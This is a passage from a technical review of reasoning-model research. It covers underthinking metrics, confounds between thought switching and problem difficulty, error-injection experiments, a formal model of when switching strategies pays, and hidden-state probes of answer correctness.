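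An error rate of 18% is tolerable for a single thought, but the 70% figure counts responses in which any thought passed, so every additional thought gives the judges another chance to make a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, they reject six wrong thoughts in a row with probability 0.818⁶, or about 0.30. They would therefore wrongly pass at least one thought in about 70% of responses made up of six wrong thoughts.

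| Thoughts in the response, all wrong | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 17 | 97% |

The last row is the most relevant to AIME. QwQ-32B-Preview used an average of 16.1 switching phrases per response on AIME 2024, which would mean about 17 thoughts if every phrase marked a real switch. Wrong responses presumably had more. The 18% is also uncertain because it comes from 55 thoughts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 30%, so the result for six thoughts could be between 48% and 89%.

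The underthinking score has the same weakness. If a response contains 17 equally long thoughts, all wrong, and the judge mistakes each for correct with probability 0.18, the expected score is about 69, because the first mistake tends to come early and most of the response lies after it. A model that never had a correct thought could therefore have scored as badly as QwQ-32B-Preview, whose reported score on AIME was 65.0.

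This doesn't show that promising thoughts are rare. The calculation predicts a false pass in nearly every AIME response, but "over 70%" suggests a lower share, so at least one of its assumptions is probably wrong, most likely the assumption of independence. If a problem is easy for a judge that has the answer, the judge may pass every thought about it, which would concentrate the false passes in a few responses. In the extreme case, where the judges pass either all of a response's wrong thoughts or none, only 18% of responses would contain a false pass, and most of the 70% would contain a thought that was actually promising.

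The 18% may also be wrong for thoughts that the model abandoned, which are the ones that matter here. A final thought usually states an answer, which the judges could compare with the one in the prompt. They couldn't do this for a thought that the model dropped halfway, so they may have made more mistakes on those. On the other hand, some of the ten false passes may not have been mistakes. The test counted a final thought as wrong if it ended in a wrong answer, but a promising approach can also end that way because of an arithmetic slip, and the judges would have been right to pass it.

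The difference between early and late thoughts is harder to explain as noise. If the judges passed wrong thoughts at a constant rate, they would pass as many late ones as early ones. Something about early thoughts must have made them more likely to pass, and the simplest explanation is that more of them were promising.

There are other explanations, though. A first thought often restates the problem and sets up notation, which gives a judge little to object to. Later thoughts tend to rely on earlier results, so they look less complete when judged on their own. Late thoughts, like late cuts, also come mostly from hard problems, where any thought is less likely to work.

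Token counts and switch counts don't depend on the judges, so the finding that these models' wrong responses were longer and had more switches is unaffected. The problems with the judges do cast doubt on how often the models dropped a promising line.

### Counting short thoughts instead

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) measures underthinking by the length of thoughts, without judging their content. It uses a capable language model, such as DeepSeek-V3, to split each trace into thoughts, then counts those shorter than a chosen number of tokens, L. This count is the "underthinking frequency".

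All six models tested on AIME 2024 produced short thoughts. QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview, had the most. Among the Qwen-based distilled versions of R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had more than the larger ones. With the cutoff for a short thought, L, set to 100 tokens, the number of short thoughts rose steadily with difficulty on MATH-500 and was higher on problems the model failed.

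Because the measure is a count, not a share, a model that writes more will tend to have a higher number. QwQ-32B, which had the most severe underthinking by this measure, averaged about 16,900 tokens on AIME 2024, the most of the five models for which the paper gives lengths. It was also the most accurate of the five, at 79.5%.

The length of a thought is also weak evidence of its quality, as one of the paper's examples shows. The task is to count the values 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 can take if you may insert parentheses but not rearrange anything. The correct answer is 4. QwQ-32B went through 198 thoughts and answered 5 because its final list included (2 × 3 × 4 + 1) × 5, which moves the 1 in front of the 5.

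The third of those thoughts was to treat the expression as a tree. This would have worked, since there are only 14 such trees and listing them gives exactly four values, but the model dropped it after well under 100 tokens. In the last thought, which was even shorter, the model tried an expression with two additions and correctly dropped it because the original has only one. With L set to 100, both thoughts count equally as underthinking.

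The threshold also misses cases. Zhang and colleagues open with a DeepSeek-R1 trace that they present as a clear example of underthinking. It contains 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each, so a typical one would be too long to count under the 100-token threshold they use for most of their comparisons.

The two definitions can give opposite results for the same trace. If a model tries three bad ideas for 80 tokens each and then solves the problem, its underthinking frequency is at least 3, but the underthinking score from Wang and colleagues excludes the response because the answer is right. If a model works on a sound proof for 2,000 tokens, drops it just before the end, and then writes 8,000 tokens of something worse, its underthinking score is at least 0.8, but its underthinking frequency may be 0. A method could therefore reduce one measure without changing the other.

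Zhang and colleagues use a separate model, rather than length, to decide when to intervene in a trace. This second model scores each dropped thought, and the reasoning model is sent back to it only if the score is high.

### Finishing the dropped line

In a stronger test, the researcher would return to the switch and make the model finish its earlier approach. The same model should do this, without the answer key, since the question is whether the line was promising for that model. It also has to be kept from switching again. Peng and colleagues do something close to this to produce training data, by suppressing words such as "wait" and "however", and roughly one thought in eight ended up as a usable example. (That isn't a rate of underthinking, because the thoughts weren't limited to wrong responses and the researchers also removed overly long examples.)

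One continuation isn't enough to judge a thought, since the same starting point can lead to different answers. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sampled several new continuations from the last sound segment of failed traces and called a failure recoverable if at least one continuation reached the right answer. Some but not all of the failures were recoverable by this standard, which becomes easier to meet with every extra attempt. With 16 attempts, a line that works only 5% of the time would pass 56% of the time.

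The share of successful continuations is more informative. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured it for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 by cutting failed traces at ten evenly spaced points and sampling 16 continuations from each, with no added text. In the traces the paper shows, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. So, at least in these traces, something later in the text made the model much less likely to succeed.

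A high success rate after an early cut still doesn't show that the model had a promising line and dropped it. The model was free to start a different approach after the cut, or it may have been able to solve the problem without the text before the cut. The study helps test the second possibility because it includes the success rate when the model starts again from the question alone.

Such a comparison also has to account for length, because a continuation test can mislead when the continuations are too short. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut the traces of two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens. He sampled four continuations from each point, with 1,024 tokens for further reasoning and 512 for the answer. In early tests, Ministral-3 seemed to have breakthroughs partway through a trace, after which continuations suddenly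 succeeded. But when Bulut allowed 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace. The later text had looked valuable because it left less work to fit into a short continuation.

Bulut compared each continuation with a fresh attempt that had as many tokens as the continuation and the text before the cut combined. He looked for cases where continuing succeeded at least 75% of the time, beat the fresh attempt by at least 50 percentage points, and led to an answer that a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens couldn't reliably reach. Only one of 178 combinations of model and problem qualified.

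Continuing still beat starting again in all nine long Ministral-3 traces for which Bulut could compare the two exactly, by a median of 31 percentage points. He had selected these traces because continuations from their last cut usually succeeded, which favours continuing. In most of the long traces, however, a fresh attempt with more tokens could also reach a 75% success rate. The existing text mainly saved tokens and rarely made an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable.

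If this holds for dropped thoughts, a model that abandons a good line may often still reach the answer, only later, provided it has enough tokens left to find another route. But Bulut cut traces at fixed lengths, not where the model changed its approach, and he tested only small models on MATH problems. The comparison still has to be made at the points where models switch. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 12 of 16 attempts when it has to finish a dropped line. If it also succeeds in 11 of 16 fresh attempts of the same total length, switching barely reduced its chance of success, but if it succeeds in only 2, switching reduced that chance a lot.

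## Does switching cause wrong answers, or does it accompany hard problems?

In small models, switching mostly accompanies hard problems. The accuracy gap between traces with and without switching shrank by more than half, to between 5 and 8 points, when researchers compared attempts at the same mathematics problem. Switching may have caused some of the remaining gap, but in some attempts the model may have switched because its reasoning had already gone wrong. Models also tend to express doubt when they recover from errors that researchers have put into their traces, which suggests that doubt can help.

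### How hard problems create the link

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy problems and 1,000 at hard ones. On the easy problems, it succeeds in 90% of attempts and switches in 10%. On the hard ones, it succeeds in 20% and switches in 60%. Suppose also that switching has no effect on whether an attempt succeeds.

The traces with a switch then include 100 attempts at easy problems, 90 of them right, and 600 at hard problems, 120 of them right, for an overall accuracy of 30%. The traces without a switch have an accuracy of 68%. Anyone who looked only at these two accuracies would conclude that switching greatly lowers accuracy.

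This is why the correlations that Wang and colleagues found between switches and wrong answers can't show whether switching causes the errors. Three other approaches give better evidence, but each has a weakness.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes differences in difficulty. The attempts may still differ in other ways, because a model that has started badly has more reason to switch approaches. Similarly, a drug can look harmful even when it helps, because people who take it are often sicker than people who don't.

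Longer traces have room for more switches, so researchers can compare traces of the same length. But switching also makes a trace longer, so matching on length can hide part of the effect of switching.

Researchers can also add doubt to a trace or remove it, then measure accuracy. This is the most convincing approach if the intervention changes nothing else, but that is hard to ensure.

### Attempts at the same problem

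The largest study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (January 2026), used GRPO to train three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and tested them every 50 training steps. Each test sampled eight responses per problem at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), for over a million traces in total. All three models attempted MATH-500 problems, and the smallest also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle that involves sliding cars around a grid to let one of them out.

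A trace counted as having a shift if it contained a phrase such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan. Rejecting an earlier answer counted as a revision, so the shifts include some repairs and overturnings as well as thought switches.

Shifts appeared in about 6.3% of all traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one, but most of this gap reflects which task it was working on. About 83% of its shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. If shifts had made no difference within any of the three tasks, its overall accuracy would still have been about 5% with a shift and 16% without one.

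The mathematics results are more informative, because the researchers also estimated the gap with a regression that compares attempts at the same problem:

| Model, on MATH-500 | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Gap (points) | Gap after adjusting for the problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.7% | 14.4% | 18.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 28.2% | 37.9 | 8.3 |
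| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.7% | 28.2% | 17.6 | 5.3 |

Difficulty accounts for between 55% and 78% of the raw gap. The adjusted gap is an average over all problems, including any that a model always or never solves, where a shift can't change the outcome. The adjusted gap is probably larger on problems that a model solves only some of the time.

The paper's appendix lists much smaller adjusted gaps, between 0.3 and 1.1 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model at three of the temperatures. These can't be right, because each one equals the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift, so they don't seem to be adjusted for the problem.

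On the crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate than the others, by 10.5 points. Adjusting for the clue reduced this to 3.3 points, which is compatible with no effect. Here the model seems to have shifted more often on clues it found easier, so the confound made shifts look helpful. (Another table in the paper puts the raw gap at minus 6.2 points for what appear to be the same traces, so the crossword result deserves little weight either way.)

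The researchers also looked for the "aha moments" that DeepSeek had described, in which a model suddenly reconsiders and solves a problem it had previously failed. To count a case, they required that every earlier checkpoint had mostly failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and that traces with a shift now did better than average. On MATH-500 at the highest temperature, only 92 of 16,000 problem-checkpoint pairs met even fairly loose thresholds.

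Some of those may be luck. In each of two examples the paper prints, the model shifted in one response out of eight, and that response was the only correct one.

Shifts in reasoning didn't become more common or more useful as training went on. But the training didn't change these models much. The smallest improved from 31% to 35% on MATH-500, a far smaller gain than DeepSeek-R1's base model made on AIME.

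The study's main limitation is that its traces are short. Its models had at most 750 tokens for a mathematics response, whereas large reasoning models often write many thousands. A model with 750 tokens has little room to try an approach, drop it and finish another, so it's unsurprising that shifts were rare and often ended in wrong answers.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 itself on MATH-500, but the results are hard to use. The paper gives R1's rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another. R1 also solved only about half of the problems, far fewer than even a small model distilled from it can. Something in the set-up, perhaps the token limit, must have kept R1 from reasoning normally.

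### Asking for a second look

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* also includes an intervention in which the researchers queried the model again after each response with the added instruction, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2% to 40.6%.

The paper gives the number of answers that changed in each direction, from which one can work out how selective the models were:

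| Model, on MATH-500 | First accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 17% | 34% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 37% | 22% | −4.2 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B was not selective, since it lost right answers at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Under the break-even formula, a model with the same two rates that starts at 80% accuracy would lose about 14 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B was somewhat selective, while Llama lost right answers at a higher rate than it fixed wrong ones.

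The gain was larger where Qwen2.5-1.5B had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the fifth of responses with the highest entropy, accuracy rose by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 points in the rest. But the uncertain responses had started at only 19.7% accuracy, so there was more to gain. Once a regression adjusted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy had almost no relationship with accuracy on the second attempt. (A smaller test on the final checkpoint did find one.)

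The experiment also compares one attempt with two. Sampling again changes some answers whatever the prompt contains, and a second attempt without the added instruction might have done as well, so reconsidering may not account for all of the 8.41 points. Nor does the experiment test whether the shifts models make unprompted are harmful.

The second attempts offer a rough check on that last question. At the highest temperature, Qwen2.5-7B's first responses were 30 points less accurate when they contained a shift. Its second attempts were 20 points less accurate when the first response had contained one. For Llama, the gap was 18 points on the first attempt and 14 on the second. A shift in one response can't cause an error in a separate one, so the gap on second attempts is what one would expect if shifts mainly occur on hard problems. However, if the model could see its first attempt when making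 the second, its mistakes may have carried over.

### Traces of the same length

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with the length of reasoning traces in *Know When to Stop*, a July paper that introduces a training method called DASH. Before training anything, they counted phrases that suggest trouble in traces from NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Phrases that mark a change of strategy, such as "alternatively" and "dead end", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in right ones.

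This ratio compares raw counts, so part of it comes from wrong traces being longer. In Wang and colleagues' data, counting switches per token reduces the corresponding ratio from 5.2 to 1.6.

Lee and colleagues therefore took 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, 32 for each AIME 2024 problem, and sorted them into five groups by length. Within each group, they compared how often the signs appeared per 100 words in right and wrong traces.

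Hedging phrases such as "wait" and "not sure" appeared about 0.5 times per 100 words whether the answer was right or wrong, so within these groups, frequent hedging did not predict that a trace would fail.

The clearest difference between wrong and right traces was in what the paper calls recomputation. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 instances per 100 words and right traces had 4.9. In the next-shortest group, the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. Wrong traces had the higher rate in every group except the longest.

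Lee and colleagues interpret this as a model working out the same quantities again and again. But their measure only detects numbers that appear at least three times close to an arithmetic sign. A model that substitutes one value after another into an equation would also score highly, even if it never repeated a calculation. Part of the difference may just be that the model searches by trial and error in some traces and finds a method in others.

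There is less evidence on strategy switches. Lee and colleagues report fewer than 0.08 switches per 100 words and conclude that recomputation accounts for most of the difference. But a low rate can still differ a lot between right and wrong traces. At 0.08 per 100 words, a 10,000-word trace would contain eight switches, and at 0.02 it would contain two. So the paper's finding that hedging is unrelated to errors at a given length doesn't extend to switching.

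The groups also mix different problems. A short wrong trace and a short right one probably come from different parts of the exam, and some problems involve more arithmetic than others. Each problem had 32 traces, so right and wrong traces could have been compared within any problem that the model solved only some of the time.

Matching on length works best when right and wrong traces overlap in length, but they often barely overlap. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues say the model's responses to hard problems fall into two clusters. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, and those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time.

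### Doubt after an inserted error

A more direct approach is to damage a reasoning trace on purpose. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* with nine open-weight reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved.

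They cut each model's own successful trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each cut they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact, or replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the changed trace eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

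Most models nearly always passed. In one case, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the condition in the problem.

In undisturbed traces, a classifier labelled about 15% of sentences as expressing doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share jumped right after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in continuations that ended with the right answer than in those that ended with a wrong one.

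This shows that doubt responds to errors, as it should, but not that the doubt produced the recovery. A model that has detected an error may write "wait" and fix the error without the word contributing to the fix.

Von Recum and colleagues also had a conventional language model paraphrase the trace up to the cut while keeping its content. The paraphrase removed most of the doubt, and the reasoning models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Of the seven changes, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it introduced no errors.

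That result fits the idea that doubt protects accuracy, but the paraphrase changed much more than doubt. It replaced the reasoning model's whole style with that of a model that doesn't reason at length, and seven of the nine models wrote traces 22% to 62% shorter. Accuracy may have fallen because the models did less reasoning of every kind.

The second result is a cleaner test. On the logic problems, the researchers added the single word "Wait" after each change and measured how much the pass rate rose, averaged over the models:

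| What came before "Wait" | Cut at 10% (points) | Cut at 50% (points) | Cut at 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound step by another model | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| A wrong step | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| A false fact | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| A paraphrased trace | +3.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| The start of an unrelated trace | +20.5 | +8.0 | +6.7 |

Adding doubt after a real error produced a gain of a point or less, presumably because the models were already recovering without it. It helped far more when the trace had switched to another topic in the model's usual style, which a model may otherwise follow for some time before it detects the change. The 3-point gain after an early paraphrase suggests that a lack of doubt was part of the problem there.

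The row with the sound step is the most relevant to whether doubt causes errors. There, adding "Wait" nudged the models to doubt correct reasoning and did no measurable harm.

However, the test would have missed small or rare harms. A problem would still have passed if its correct continuations fell from eight to six. The test also used only problems that all nine models had solved, which probably excludes most of the few problems on which models repeatedly overturn correct answers. Finally, the test examined a moment of doubt, and a model can doubt a step, check it and carry on without switching approach.

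### When does switching pay?

Some switching is sensible, because a failed attempt at one approach provides information about that approach. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea in a small mathematical model.

There are m possible approaches to a problem. The model starts with approach i with probability πᵢ, and an attempt with that approach succeeds with probability θᵢ. After a failed attempt, the model switches with probability ρ, choosing at random among the other approaches, and otherwise tries the same approach again. With two attempts in total, the possibility of switching changes the chance of success by

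gain = ρ × Σ πᵢ(1 − θᵢ)(θ̄₋ᵢ − θᵢ)

where θ̄₋ᵢ is the average success rate of all the approaches other than i. The factor πᵢ(1 − θᵢ) is the probability that the model starts with approach i and fails. The last factor is what it gains on average by moving to another approach. Switching pays if failures come mostly from approaches that are worse than the alternatives.

Suppose a problem has two approaches, a good one that works 80% of the time and a poor one that works 20% of the time, and the model starts with the good one 70% of the time. Its first attempt fails in 38% of all cases, 14% with the good approach and 24% with the poor one. So although the model usually chooses the good approach, when its first attempt fails, it has probably used the poor one.

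If it always repeats the same approach after a failure, its overall chance of success is 78%. If it always switches, the chance is 84%. The formula gives the same difference:

0.7 × 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.3 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.084 + 0.144 = 0.06

Staying with a failed approach would therefore lower this model's chance of success by 6 points. But if the model started with the good approach 90% of the time, most failures would happen by chance despite using the good approach, and switching would lower its chance of success from 90% to 84%. The break-even point in this example is 80%. A model that is better at choosing its first approach should be slower to abandon it.

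All this assumes that the model switches only after an attempt has failed. Choraria and colleagues also analyze switching at random times, without evidence of failure. Random switching helps only if a random choice of approach beats the model's own choice. In the example, a random choice succeeds 50% of the time and the model's own choice 62%, so random switching does harm. Underthinking is closer to random switching, because the model leaves an approach before it knows whether the approach works.

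Mistaken doubt also reduces the benefit of switching. Suppose the model in the example wrongly treats 10% of its successful first attempts as failures and has to accept whatever the second attempt produces. Always switching then beats always staying by 3 points instead of 6. At 20%, the advantage disappears. The value of switching depends on how well the model can tell a failed attempt from a successful one.

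Choraria and colleagues didn't test this part of their theory on real traces. They point out that "wait" may signal a change of approach or mere rumination, and that telling the two apart would require an outside judge. The formula gives the conditions under which switching helps, but there are no measured values of π and θ to put into it.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a different theory, based on where the model goes back to. It treats a solution as a chain of steps in which one early mistake invalidates every later step. If the model can find the first wrong step, it can rule out all continuations of that step at once. The number of attempts it needs then grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas the number of independent attempts needed can grow exponentially.

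If a model detects only mistakes in the second half of the chain, it keeps rebuilding on the same faulty beginning. Under the theory's assumptions, a model working on a 20-step solution could fail 1,000 times this way without becoming any more likely to get the first step right. Its trace would be full of doubt and revision but would never address the early mistake.

Models have improved unevenly at finding the first mistake in a solution. Von Recum and colleagues tested this with BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of faulty solutions in which the model has to locate the first wrong step. On multistep arithmetic, QwQ-32B found it 90% of the time and the older GPT-4 44%. On word sorting, QwQ-32B found it 53% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B 29%. Even 29% could be enough in Wolf and colleagues' theory, which requires only that the model finds the first mistake reasonably often after encountering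 it several times.

Wolf and colleagues also looked at real traces on AIME 2025, measuring how often a model succeeded when it continued from different points. This rate generally rose over the course of successful traces, but stayed low and fluctuated in unsuccessful ones. Self-corrections sometimes lowered the rate and sometimes raised it by a lot. Two traces with the same number of switches can therefore have very different chances of success, depending on which lines of reasoning the model abandoned and which it took up.

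## When a model doubts a right answer, do its internal states show that the answer is right?

When a model writes a right answer, its internal states often show that the answer is right, at least in small and medium-sized open models. A simple classifier can use these states to tell right candidate answers from wrong ones much better than chance, though part of what it detects may be how hard the problem is. By the end of a trace that reaches a wrong answer, however, the internal states usually give such a classifier little sign that the answer is wrong. A model that abandons a right answer therefore seems more likely to be mistaken than to be withholding what it knows, but the evidence is indirect.

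### Reading correctness from the internal states

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every token the model processes. These lists are the model's internal states, and its next-token predictions depend on them. A probe is a small classifier trained on these states to predict some property of the text, such as whether the answer just written is right. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

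In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six open models: QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the candidate answer in each piece and check it against the answer key. The probe learned to predict the result from the last layer's state at the end of the piece. In many cases a weighted sum of the numbers in that state was enough, so the information was easy to extract.

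The main measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. The best result, above 0.9, was for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation on AIME, but it comes from only 104 answers to 25 problems. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a conventional model, did much worse, which suggests that training on long traces makes correctness easier to detect.

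The probes were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report in the text that the average calibration error is below 0.1, but six of the 24 combinations of model and test set have errors between 0.10 and 0.14. Calibration transferred poorly to harder problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe had a calibration error of 0.28 when it was trained on MATH and tested on AIME.

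These scores pool answers from many problems, so they are hard to apply to cases where a model overturns a right answer. If half of the problems were easy, with 95% of candidate answers right, and half were hard, with 40% right, a probe that detected only whether a problem was hard would have an AUC of 0.81. But it would give 41 and 47 the same score in the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, because both answer the same problem. To show that a model's internal states indicate that the answer it is about to discard is right, a probe has to separate right from wrong answers to the same problem.

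Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe could predict whether the next candidate answer would be right before the model had written it. The probe's accuracy on MATH was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of the trace and 79% at its peak. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 77% of this model's candidate answers on MATH were right, so a classifier that labelled every answer right would score about the same. Models also mostly confirm their previous answer, so a probe that can judge that answer can usually predict whether the next one will be right.

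Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to stop the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH. Stopping at the first answer that scored above 0.85 cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A cutoff of 0.9 cut token use by 19% and didn't change accuracy. They conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but doesn't use this information efficiently.

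The model may still make some use of the information encoded in its internal states. It kept checking answers that the probe scored highly, but models seldom abandon right answers when they check, and the encoded information could be part of the reason. A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the internal states and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

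*Conserved Verdicts* found that this same model lost an early right answer in 2.2% of traces on the harder MATH-500 problems. If the probe had given those answers high scores, stopping at them should have raised accuracy by a point or two. Accuracy did not change, so either the probe was unsure about the answers that the model later overturned, or stopping early prevented about as many corrections of wrong answers as losses of right ones.

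### The internal states at the end of a wrong trace

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026) tested what probes can detect when a trace goes wrong, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right reached an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The internal states improved prediction, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance.

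They also sampled new continuations from many points in each wrong trace. In some traces, continuations could reach the right answer up to a certain step, but almost none could after this collapse. In others, some continuations succeeded from every point tested. The probe's score at the end of either kind of trace should have been low, since the answer was wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.5 or higher in 81% of the collapsed traces and 47% of the recoverable ones. On problems that the model could almost never solve, the probe missed about as many wrong answers as in the collapsed traces.

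When a model permanently abandons a right answer, its success rate should collapse like this, because continuations from a right answer usually succeed and those from a firmly held wrong answer usually fail. But the 81% figure can't simply be applied to abandoned right answers, because in most collapsed traces the success rate was already low just before the collapse, so the model probably never had a secure right answer. The result also depends on how the probe was trained. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, tended to score collapsed traces lower than recoverable ones, the opposite of the first probe.

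The probes also could not reliably find the step where the collapse happened. At 4 billion parameters, a probe trained to find this step did not beat a rule that always guesses the same relative position in the trace in any of ten runs. That rule is hard to beat because collapses typically come about 70% of the way through. An average of five probes did beat it in one of two training set-ups. Two technical problems may have worsened the probes' results. For about half the traces, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step, and the location of each collapse was estimated from only 4 to 16 continuations per point.

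The model's own probabilities are also of little help late in a wrong trace. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B answer AIME problems at many points in its reasoning and recorded the average probability it gave to the tokens of each answer. In right traces, this confidence rose early, often long before the model stopped writing, and stayed high. In wrong traces, which were about twice as long, it fluctuated but tended to rise by the end, so early confidence separated right traces from wrong ones better than late confidence did.

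When a model finishes with a wrong answer, its internal states and probabilities mostly resemble those of a model with a right one. If this also holds when the model has abandoned a right answer, these results tentatively suggest that 47 is the answer its final state supports, and that the model gives the user this wrong answer honestly.

Two things could change that conclusion. First, a high score for 47 at the end doesn't rule out a high score for 41, and the score for 41 after the model rejects it matters most. Second, in 53% of the recoverable wrong traces from the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored the final answer as probably wrong. In those cases, the model's states contained a usable warning that a user who saw only a confident final answer wouldn't have received.

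### Does low confidence make a model reconsider?

The most explicit account of why models doubt correct work comes from Qiao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*. They assign each step i of a trace a confidence cᵢ and a threshold tᵢ, both between 0 and 1. The model reflects if

cᵢ < tᵢ

and otherwise continues. They call it a "confidence deficit" when a correct step falls below the threshold. They also propose that the threshold rises sharply once the trace contains an answer, which would explain why models keep checking answers they already seem sure of.

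Suppose the model's confidence in 41 in the invented trace is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, it would answer 41. If writing down an answer raises the threshold to 0.9, the model writes "Wait" instead. This would explain why the check begins but not why it goes wrong, since a model could doubt 41, check it properly and keep it.

Qiao and colleagues tested two parts of this account on distilled DeepSeek models. In one experiment, they inserted a phrase expressing confidence where the model had begun to reflect, then had it continue from there. Some phrases made reflection much less likely, and others made little difference. Even after the most effective phrases, the model reflected more than 20% of the time. The effect fits the account, but a confident phrase also makes confident text a more natural continuation, whatever the model's internal states contain about the step.

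In the other, they added the words "So I'm" after an answer and summed the probabilities of continuations that express certainty. The total was low just after the first answer, rose sharply after one round of checking, and averaged 0.93 by the last round. So at least the first check coincided with a real change in what the model was likely to write.

Qiao and colleagues infer that the threshold must be high after an answer because the model keeps checking even when its confidence is high, but a habit of checking several times would produce the same behavior. The evidence for a confidence deficit before the first answer is even weaker. The "So I'm" measure stays close to zero there, so the researchers treat reflection itself as the sign of low confidence, a limitation they acknowledge. This part of the account is therefore circular, because reflection is the only evidence of the low confidence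 that is supposed to cause it.

*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model keeps checking because it defers too much to the user and tries to please them. This explanation is based on an analogy with people who judge themselves by others' opinions, and the paper's measurements come from the text alone. A second language model judged that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B repeatedly rechecked correct information in about 60% of MATH-500 traces but in only 6% of GSM8K traces.

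As a remedy, they prompted the model to check first whether the question contained all the necessary information, and then to answer in as few tokens as possible. Self-doubt fell from 62% to 38% on MATH-500 but rose from 6% to 17% on GSM8K. The fall on MATH-500 doesn't show that deference caused the self-doubt, because asking for a short answer would discourage rechecking, whatever its cause.

### Confidence that forms too early

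A model can also settle on an answer too soon and spend the rest of the trace defending it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the model answer at eleven evenly spaced points in each trace and recorded how often these answers matched its final one. They labelled the confidence premature if agreement didn't rise clearly over the trace (a rank correlation with position below 0.4). They had OpenAI's o3-mini count the logical flaws in traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

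| Test set | Flaws per trace, premature confidence | Flaws per trace, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
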